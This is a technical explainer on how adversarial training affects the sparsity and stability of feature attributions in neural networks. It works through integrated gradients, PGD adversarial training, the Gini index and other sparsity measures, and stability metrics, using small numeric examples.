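# Sparsity and Stability of Feature Attributions in Adversarially Robust Networks

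## Feature attributions and adversarial training

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that output. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and those of a loan application are entries such as income and existing debt. Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier hard to fool. It slightly alters each training example in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, then fits the classifier to the altered examples.

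Adversarial training was developed to defend models, but Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, asked whether it also changes the feature attributions used to explain them. They asked whether an adversarially trained model has sparser attributions than an ordinarily trained one, with a few features carrying most of the total, and whether its attributions are more stable, changing little when the input changes little. Chalasani, Jha and colleagues (2018) first posted the work as a preprint. A 2019 version was titled *Concise and Stable Explanations using Adversarial Training*, but the published title omits the word "stable".

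### Classifiers, losses and attributions

A classifier takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and picks a class. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, it can compute a single score and pick $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The simplest score is a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. Logistic regression passes this sum through an S-shaped function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to get a probability. Logistic regression is a one-layer network, meaning a model whose output is a function of one weighted sum of its inputs.

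The weights come from training. A loss function $L(x, y; w)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. For logistic regression the usual loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,(w \cdot x)})$, which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and which keeps growing as the score moves further in the wrong direction. Natural training means choosing the weights that minimise the average loss over unaltered examples:

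$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x, y; w)\big]$$

An invented loan model has two features, income and existing debt, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and weights $w = (3, -1)$. An applicant with $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ gets a score of $1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$, which the S-shaped function turns into a probability of about 0.73 that the applicant will repay. The two terms explain the score directly, since income added 1.8 and debt subtracted 0.8.

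In a deep network, no single weight captures a pixel's effect on the output, because the pixel acts through many paths across many layers. The nearest equivalent of a linear model's coefficient is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. Multiplying the gradient by the feature values is a reasonable first attempt at an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this can fail with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

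### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is integrated gradients (IG). It needs a second input to compare with, the baseline $u$, which stands for the absence of any signal. For images they use an all-black picture. IG follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature:

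$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, u) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u + \alpha(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, an average over evenly spaced points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change in input, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the entire change in output.

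That the number comes out right is no accident. IG has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x, u) = F(x) - F(u)$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the output on the line changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of $(x_i - u_i)$ times the gradient for feature $i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 shows that the IG values sum to the total change in output. This property, completeness, gives meaning to an attribution's magnitude and sign, according to the 2023 review of the axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. A feature with an attribution of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the difference between this output and the baseline's output.

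IG attributions depend heavily on the baseline. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the loan score's attributions are the earlier 1.8 and −0.8, which sum to 1.0. If the bank instead compares the applicant with a middling one, $u = (0.5, 0.5)$, whose score is also 1.0, the attributions become $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ for income and $-1 \times 0.3 = -0.3$ for debt. These sum to zero because the two applicants have the same score. Both explanations are correct, each relative to its own baseline.

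Researchers must also choose an attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that add up gradients along one path from baseline to input, only IG always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Later authors have found other sets of axioms that single out IG, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cautions that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

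There are credible alternatives outside that class. The best known come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. This rule switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages the changes over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley rule on $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature along the whole line from baseline to input and so determines the output. The Shapley rule gives each feature a half, because in either order the output stays at 0 until the second switch. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

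With $d$ features there are $d!$ orders, so nobody computes exact Shapley values for images. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced DeepSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them by passing multipliers backwards from the output to the input, as the earlier method DeepLIFT does. The result is generally an approximation for deep networks, but it is exact for a fully linear model, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) explains.

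### Why sparse and stable attributions are attractive

Chalasani and colleagues motivate sparsity (they write "sparseness") with the example of a bank that uses a model to approve or refuse loans. Customers, data scientists and regulators will want a simple explanation of a particular decision. Suppose the model has 200 features. If three of them carry nearly all of the attribution, the bank can name those three and leave little out. If the attribution is spread evenly over all 200, then by completeness any short list accounts for only a small fraction of the score, so the bank cannot give an explanation that is both short and honest. Chalasani and colleagues add that IG attributions are often spread out in practice, because artifacts in the training data lead models to rely on features with little or no real bearing on the outcome.

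Stability also matters to the same applicant. Suppose she corrects her stated income by a trivial amount and the decision stays the same, but the main reason for it switches from debt to length of employment. She would have little cause to trust either reason and would not know which to work on before applying again. Chalasani and colleagues ask that an attribution not vary much in a small neighbourhood of the input, and they cite earlier evidence that natural training often fails to achieve this. To test both properties, they measure sparsity with the Gini index and stability by the largest change in the attribution that a small perturbation of the input can cause.

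### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Small perturbations have been studied for longer in security than in feature attribution. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The standard example, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. The network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies a copy that looks identical to a human. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example.

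A norm measures the size of a change to the input, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits that size. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, an adversary may change every feature at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the vector of changes $\delta$ may have a Euclidean length $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$ of at most $\varepsilon$, so a large change to one feature leaves less for the others. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow much larger changes under $\ell_\infty$ than under $\ell_2$. For example, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 permits changes with a Euclidean length of up to $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$.

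For a linear score one can work out the worst change by hand. Go back to the loan applicant with score 1.0 and weights $(3, -1)$, and give an adversary who wants the loan refused an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Lowering income by 0.1 costs the applicant 0.3 points. Raising debt by 0.1 costs another 0.1. The total is 0.4, or $0.1 \times (|3| + |-1|)$, and no permitted change can do worse, because feature $i$ can never contribute more than $\varepsilon|w_i|$. In general, a linear score can move by at most

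$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The sum of absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, is the $\ell_1$ norm of the weight vector and the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The dual of a norm gives the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 in that norm can cause in a linear function. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use the same definition in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* and note that $\ell_2$ is its own dual. So with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the applicant's score can fall by at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.32$. The $\ell_\infty$ adversary needs a budget of $1.0/4 = 0.25$ to reduce the score to zero.

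The effect is mild with two features, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that it grows with the number of features while the budget stays fixed. With 10,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a change too small to notice in any one feature moves the score by 10. They argued that this is the main cause of adversarial examples, even in deep networks, because those behave largely linearly. In their test, a plain logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1).

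### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The standard defence puts the adversary inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget reads:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; w)\Big]$$

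The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that most increases the loss on this example for the current weights. Training is the outer minimum and chooses weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers natural training.

For logistic regression, the inner problem has an exact solution, given in the loan example. The adversary shifts every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the correct label, $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers the score for that label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. A deep network has no such formula. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network as linear near the input and took one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. Mądry and colleagues found that, when $\varepsilon$ was large, networks trained against this one-step attack overfitted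 to it and had no robustness to stronger attacks.

They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original input $x$. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every feature by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any feature that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

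$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y; w))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ denotes the projection that pulls the example back. The method increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and $\varepsilon = 8$. After the last step, the training procedure updates the weights on the perturbed example as if it were an ordinary one.

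PGD only approximates the inner maximum. It finds a high-loss point within the budget but cannot prove that no worse one exists. The evidence that it comes close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended in different places but with nearly the same loss. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

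Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use it for its explanations. In these 2017 experiments, a large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after natural training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### From robustness to explanations

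The min-max objective contains no term for attributions, so any effect on explanations would be a by-product of robustness. The loan model gives a reason to expect such an effect. Each unit of weight on any feature lets an $\ell_\infty$ adversary move the score by another $\varepsilon$. Compared with natural training, adversarial training therefore adds a penalty for weight on features that barely help the prediction, and in a linear model a feature with no weight gets no attribution. This is only a hint, and a weak one for deep networks, which have no single weight vector to shrink. Chalasani and colleagues accordingly proved results about both sparsity and stability for one-layer networks, but ran experiments only on sparsity for deep image classifiers.

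## How the sparsity of an attribution is measured

Chalasani and colleagues call an attribution sparse if only the features that truly predict the output contribute significantly, while irrelevant or weakly relevant features contribute almost nothing. This definition requires the attribution to be concentrated on a few features and those features to be relevant. Checking concentration requires only the attribution values, but checking relevance requires some knowledge of the model. For example, an attribution that assigns 95% of a loan refusal to the applicant's postcode is concentrated even if the model never used the postcode. Chalasani and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini index, which captures only concentration, as do nearly all alternative measures.

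### The Gini index

Economists devised the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Here the features take the place of people, and the absolute values of their attributions take the place of wealth. Sort the $d$ absolute values upwards, so that $v_{(1)}$ is the smallest and $v_{(d)}$ the largest, and write $\|v\|_1$ for their sum. The index is

$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\left(\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}\right)$$

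The fraction $v_{(k)}/\|v\|_1$ is a feature's share of the total. The bracketed term is a weight that falls from nearly 1 for the smallest entry to nearly 0 for the largest, so the index drops when small entries make up much of the total.

For $v = (0, 0, 1, 3)$, the zeros add nothing to the sum. The entry 1 is a quarter of the total and has weight 0.375, and the entry 3 is three quarters of the total and has weight 0.125. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.09375 in both cases, so $G = 1 - 2 \times 0.1875 = 0.625$. Four equal entries would give 0, and a single non-zero entry would give 0.75.

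The Gini index can also be read from a graph. With the features ordered from smallest to largest attribution, the horizontal axis shows the share of features counted so far, and the vertical axis shows their share of the total attribution. If all attributions are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. Hurley and Rickard (2008) explain in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that the Gini index is twice the area between this diagonal and the curve. For $v$, the curve stays at 0 for the first half of the features, reaches 0.25 at three quarters and ends at 1. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the curve is 0.1875, so the index is $2 \times (0.5 - 0.1875) = 0.625$.

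The supplement to Chalasani and colleagues' paper has the right formula but describes it incorrectly in two ways. It gives the index of a vector with one non-zero entry as 1, but the formula gives $1 - 1/d$. The two values differ by about 0.001 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, but by 0.25 for four features. The supplement also equates the index with 0.5 minus the area under the curve, but that quantity is only half the index. Implementing that description literally would give 0.3125 for $v$.

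The formula needs absolute values because positive and negative attributions can cancel. With a middling applicant as the baseline, the loan applicant from the previous section had attributions of 0.3 for income and −0.3 for debt. These sum to zero, so without absolute values the formula would divide by zero. With them, the two entries are equal and the index is 0. With the all-zero baseline, the same applicant had attributions of 1.8 and −0.8, which give an index of about 0.19 (the maximum for two features is 0.5). Because the index depends on the baseline, a comparison of two models needs the same baseline for both, and Chalasani and colleagues fix one for each dataset.

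### Criteria for a sparsity measure

Chalasani and colleagues chose the Gini index partly because of a comparison by Hurley and Rickard, who checked fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from the economics of wealth inequality, which is why they have names like "Robin Hood". The table applies each criterion to $(0, 0, 1, 3)$, which has a Gini index of 0.625 before any change.

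| Criterion | Requirement | Changed vector | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one, by less than half the gap between them, lowers sparsity | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 0.375 |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by the same positive number changes nothing | (0, 0, 10, 30) | 0.625 |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same positive amount to unequal entries lowers sparsity | (1, 1, 2, 4) | 0.313 |
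| Cloning | Appending a copy of the whole vector changes nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3) | 0.625 |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, enlarging it further raises sparsity | (0, 0, 1, 30) | 0.734 |
| Babies | Appending a zero raises sparsity | (0, 0, 0, 1, 3) | 0.700 |

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria, but the criteria overlap, so this is a somewhat weaker endorsement than it sounds. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. Taking the same fraction from every entry except the largest and giving it all to the largest is Robin Hood in reverse, so it raises sparsity. Scaling the whole vector up until the smaller entries return to their original values then leaves sparsity unchanged. After both steps, only the largest entry has grown and sparsity has risen, as Bill Gates requires. Hurley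 and Rickard also show that Babies follows from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning.

Rising Tide follows from Robin Hood and Scaling as well. Adding the same amount to unequal entries and then scaling the vector back to its old total moves the entries towards their average, as a series of Robin Hood transfers would. So a measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning satisfies all six criteria. Of these three, only Cloning distinguishes the Gini index from its closest rival, and Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications. The Gini index and most of the criteria also come from the study of wealth, so it is not very surprising that the index fits them well. Robin Hood and Scaling probably matter most for comparing attributions, and several measures lack one or both.

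### Small attributions and sparse attributions

The closest rival is Hoyer sparsity, which compares the sum of the entries with their Euclidean length:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

For $(0, 0, 1, 3)$ this is $(2 - 4/\sqrt{10})/(2 - 1) \approx 0.735$. Equal entries give 0, and a single non-zero entry gives 1. Hoyer sparsity fails only Cloning, because appending a copy of $v$ lowers it from 0.735 to 0.569. This hardly matters when two models explain the same images, since the number of features is then fixed, and Hurley and Rickard accept either measure in that case. It matters more when the inputs have different numbers of features, such as a 57-column table and a photograph.

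Another approach borrows entropy from information theory. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) turns each absolute attribution into a share of the total, $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$, and defines the complexity of the explanation as

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Low complexity means high sparsity. For $v$ the shares are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the complexity is 0.562 on a scale from 0 to $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Hurley and Rickard's fifteen measures include some entropy measures that do badly, but none of them uses these shares. This version satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling. It fails Babies because appending a zero leaves it at 0.562, and Cloning because appending a copy of the vector raises it by $\ln 2$. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, acknowledges that entropy is convenient to compute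 but doubts that it matches how people think of complexity. The same doubt applies to the Gini index.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) uses two simpler measures for input gradients. Thresholded sparsity is the share of gradient components whose magnitude is below a chosen cut-off. The raw $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the magnitudes, without normalization. The next table shows the values of all these measures, and a plain count of zeros, for three vectors: $v$, $v$ divided by ten, and a vector with four small, equal entries.

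| Measure | Sparser when | (0, 0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | higher | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Hoyer sparsity | higher | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.386 |
| Share of exact zeros | higher | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Share below 0.5 | higher | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Raw $\ell_1$ norm | lower | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

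The faint vector is as spread out as a vector can be, yet the raw $\ell_1$ norm ranks it as the sparsest of the three, and thresholded sparsity gives it a perfect score. Under both measures, an attribution can score as sparse just because its entries are small. Thresholded sparsity is easy to fix by setting the cut-off as a fraction of each attribution's largest entry. The $\ell_1$ norm also fails the Robin Hood criterion, because moving magnitude from one entry to another doesn't change the sum.

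The $\ell_1$ norm of an attribution does not reliably measure its sparsity. If integrated gradients produces no negative attributions, completeness makes their $\ell_1$ norm equal to the change in output, whether one pixel carries all of it or 784 pixels share it equally. The norm is useful in training, because penalising the $\ell_1$ norm of a linear model's weights tends to drive some of them to zero, but a low norm does not show that any of them are zero.

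This confusion is a risk in research on adversarial training. Lunk and colleagues find that adversarial training lowers the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradients. With a fixed cut-off, this shrinkage would raise thresholded sparsity even if the pattern of the gradient stayed the same. They also report the same trend in Hoyer sparsity, which is better evidence because it ignores scale.

### Relevance and the toolkit definitions

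No measure in the table depends on which features an attribution picks out. Hurley and Rickard make it a basic condition that reordering the entries must not change the score. So $(0, 0, 1, 3)$ and $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ get the same score on every measure, though one attribution credits the last two features and the other the first two. At most one of them can be right about a given prediction. Finding out which, if either, requires testing the model, for example by removing features and recording how the output changes, as in a faithfulness test.

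One definition in this family does use the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* reports that Nguyen and Martínez define effective complexity as the smallest number of important features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. An attribution that ranks useless features highly would score badly, because many features would have to be kept to bring the loss within the tolerance. But *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of attribution methods and metrics, uses the same name for a count of attributions above a threshold. That count doesn't use the model, and it again has the problem of scale.

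Software toolkits have made the Gini index a standard metric, usually under the name "sparseness". Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, applies the index to absolute attributions, cites Chalasani and colleagues, and treats higher scores as better. By default it first divides each attribution by its maximum, but scaling does not change the index. Its documentation also repeats the relevance half of the original definition, describing a test for whether truly predictive features receive significant contributions. The index cannot test that, since nothing in the formula identifies the predictive features. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* goes further and wrongly describes the Gini score as ensuring that features with genuine influence have substantial contributions. The *Sparseness* page of Xplique, another toolkit, correctly states that the metric needs neither the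 model nor the target labels and evaluates only the explanation.

Even where toolkits agree on the index, the details differ:

- Xplique averages an image's colour channels before it computes the index. A CIFAR-10 picture then has 1,024 values instead of 3,072, and the two versions need not give the same score.
- A variant in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.functional.gini* rescales the index so that a single non-zero entry scores exactly 1. It gives 0.833 for $(0, 0, 1, 3)$, and it no longer satisfies Cloning.
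- *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), a study of how reliable such metrics are, prints the Gini formula twice, once with an extra factor of $d - 1$ in the denominator. Taken literally, that version gives 0.208 for the same vector and can never exceed $1/d$. It is almost certainly a misprint.

There is a bigger discrepancy in *xai_evals* (2025), a toolkit that defines "sparseness" as the share of attributions that are exactly zero. The vector $(0.001, 0.001, 1, 3)$ has a sparseness of 0 by this definition and a Gini index of 0.624. Hurley and Rickard reject exact counts for noisy data because a tiny value counts the same as a large one. The definition of "complexity" also varies. In *xai_evals* it is the share of non-zero attributions, or 1 minus the toolkit's sparseness, whereas Xplique uses it for the entropy measure. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark that pairs the Gini index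 with entropy, rescales the entropy to run from 0 to 1. Interpreting a published sparseness or complexity score therefore requires knowing its formula.

Treating higher scores as better is also a choice. For example, a model might average 100 temperature sensors that all read one degree above the baseline. Each sensor contributes a hundredth of the change in output, so the correct attribution has a Gini index of 0. A sparser attribution would score higher but be wrong. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* accepts that an explanation with equal attributions counts as complex even when it is faithful. *NObSP* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, reports Quantus's sparseness alongside a faithfulness measure for tabular data, on the grounds that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods.

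### Sparse inputs and the improvement over natural training

A high sparsity score can also come from the input. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, its integrated-gradients attribution is zero, whatever the model has learned. With a black baseline, this applies to most pixels in an MNIST image.

The size of this effect follows from the area reading of the index. Suppose a share $s$ of the attributions are zero, and let $G_{\text{rest}}$ be the Gini index of the others taken alone. The cumulative curve stays flat up to $s$ and then follows the curve of the remaining features, squeezed into the remaining width. The index of the whole attribution is therefore

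$$G = s + (1 - s)\,G_{\text{rest}}$$

In $(0, 0, 1, 3)$, half the entries are zero and the pair $(1, 3)$ has an index of 0.25. The index of the whole vector is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$, as before. The attribution for a digit with 80% black pixels has an index of at least 0.8 under any model, including an untrained one.

Categorical data has the same problem. Chalasani and colleagues use the Mushroom dataset, which describes each mushroom by 22 categorical features such as colour or odour. One-hot encoding gives every possible category its own column, with a 1 if the category applies and a 0 otherwise. This produces 120 columns, and each mushroom has a 1 in exactly 22 of them. With an all-zero baseline, the other 98 get no attribution, so the index cannot fall below $98/120 \approx 0.82$. Plain input gradients avoid this effect because they are not multiplied by the feature's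 value, so even a black pixel can have a large gradient.

Chalasani and colleagues saw that even naturally trained models would score well on such data. Their answer was to report the improvement over natural training instead of the index itself. For an input $x$ and a model trained with perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the improvement is

$$dG(x; \varepsilon) = G^{\text{adv}}(x; \varepsilon) - G^{\text{nat}}(x)$$

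where $G^{\text{adv}}$ and $G^{\text{nat}}$ are the Gini indices of the two models' attributions for the same input and baseline. They average $dG$ over the test set. They also compute the corresponding improvement for models with natural training plus an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, to see whether a standard method of making weights sparse would do as well.

The subtraction removes the amount that a sparse input adds to both models' indices, but not the factor $1 - s$. Suppose adversarial training raises the index among the non-zero attributions from 0.3 to 0.5. Then $dG$ is 0.2 on inputs with no zeros, but only 0.04 on digits with 80% black pixels. On the Mushroom data, $dG$ cannot exceed 0.175, even if training turned an even spread over the 22 active columns into a single non-zero attribution. Values of $dG$ are therefore comparable between two training methods on one dataset, which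 is how Chalasani and colleagues mainly use them, but a larger $dG$ on one dataset than on another need not mean a stronger effect. Computing the index only over features that differ from the baseline would remove most of this distortion.

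## How the stability of an attribution is measured

Chalasani and colleagues write the largest change in the attribution within a small neighbourhood of the input as

$$\max_{x' \in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}(x', u) - \mathrm{IG}(x, u)\big\|_1$$

Here $N(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The model, the baseline $u$ and the attribution method stay fixed. The formula adds up the absolute differences between the two inputs' attributions for each feature, so a lower value means a more stable attribution. For the loan score, the IG attribution of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - u_i)$, so under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 the worst-case total change in the attributions is 0.4, the same as the worst-case change in the score.

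By completeness, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(u)$ at $x$ and to $F(x') - F(u)$ at $x'$, so the changes in attribution sum to $F(x') - F(x)$, the change in the model's output. The absolute values of these changes add up to at least $|F(x') - F(x)|$. This means an IG attribution is never more stable than the output in this sense, but it can be much less stable, because large changes with opposite signs cancel in the sum. Chalasani and colleagues prove their stability theorem for a substitute for this maximum that is easier to analyse.

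### Distances, ratios and rankings

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also search for the worst nearby input, but they divide the change in the attribution by the distance between the inputs. With $\phi(x)$ for the attribution at $x$ under any method, their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2}$$

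Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write the formula with "argmax", which would return the input $x'$ itself, but they use the maximum value of the ratio. Later work such as *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) writes it with a maximum instead. The search is local because very different inputs need not share an explanation. For categorical data, where tiny perturbations make little sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each example only with nearby examples in the test set. They don't specify an ideal value and use the estimate only to compare methods.

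The division causes trouble for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, z)$. The gradient of this function jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. For an input at $z = 0.001$, a neighbour just below zero gives a ratio of about 1,000, and for an input at $z = 0.00001$ the ratio is about 100,000. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is

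$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

which equals 1 in both ReLU examples if $r$ is large enough to reach across zero. It has the same form as the definition of Chalasani and colleagues, but it allows any attribution method and usually uses the $\ell_2$ norm. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for plain gradients and 0.23 for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

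*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) compares feature rankings before and after a perturbation that does not change the predicted class, because users often look only at the most important features. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that remain in the top $k$ after the perturbation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings and equals 1 if the order is unchanged.

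Agarwal and colleagues introduced relative input, representation and output stability in 2022. According to *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, these measures relate the change in the attribution to the change in the input, in the network's intermediate representations or in its logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. They compare neighbouring inputs with the same predicted class, and lower values indicate greater stability. Relative output stability is high when the attribution changes a lot while the logits barely change. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) pairs it with an input-side measure, the structural similarity between the saliency maps of a clean image and a noisy copy. Because the noise is random, that similarity describes typical changes and can miss the worst one.

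The choice of measure can reverse a comparison of stability. Suppose an input change of length 0.2 alters an IG attribution of $(5, 4, 1, 0)$. In one case the two leading features nearly swap values, and in the other every attribution doubles. By completeness, the output changes by 0.1 in the first case and by 10 in the second. The table uses absolute rather than relative changes to keep the arithmetic simple.

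| Measure | Change to (4, 5.1, 1, 0) | Change to (10, 8, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ change | 2.1 | 10 |
| $\ell_2$ change | 1.49 | 6.48 |
| $\ell_2$ change per unit of input change | 7.4 | 32.4 |
| $\ell_2$ change per unit of output change | 14.9 | 0.65 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 1 |

The doubling scores as less stable than the swap on the first three measures, and as more stable on the other three. The first three also depend on the model's scale. Dividing a model's scores by ten makes its attributions look ten times more stable on these measures, even though every predicted class stays the same. Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks input gradients, so a lower max-sensitivity after adversarial training could come from smaller gradients that vary just as much in proportion to their size.

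### Why an attribution can change when the prediction does not

The function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how a small change in the input can cause a large change in the attribution. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ the output is 1.01 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, since only the larger feature affects the output. At $(1.00, 1.01)$ the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$, even though each feature changed by only 0.01. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients (IG) changes just as abruptly, from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$.

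In general, the inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, while moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.

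Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a theorem for networks with smooth activation functions. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs with the same output,

$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood and $d(x, x')$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. On a strongly folded surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients.

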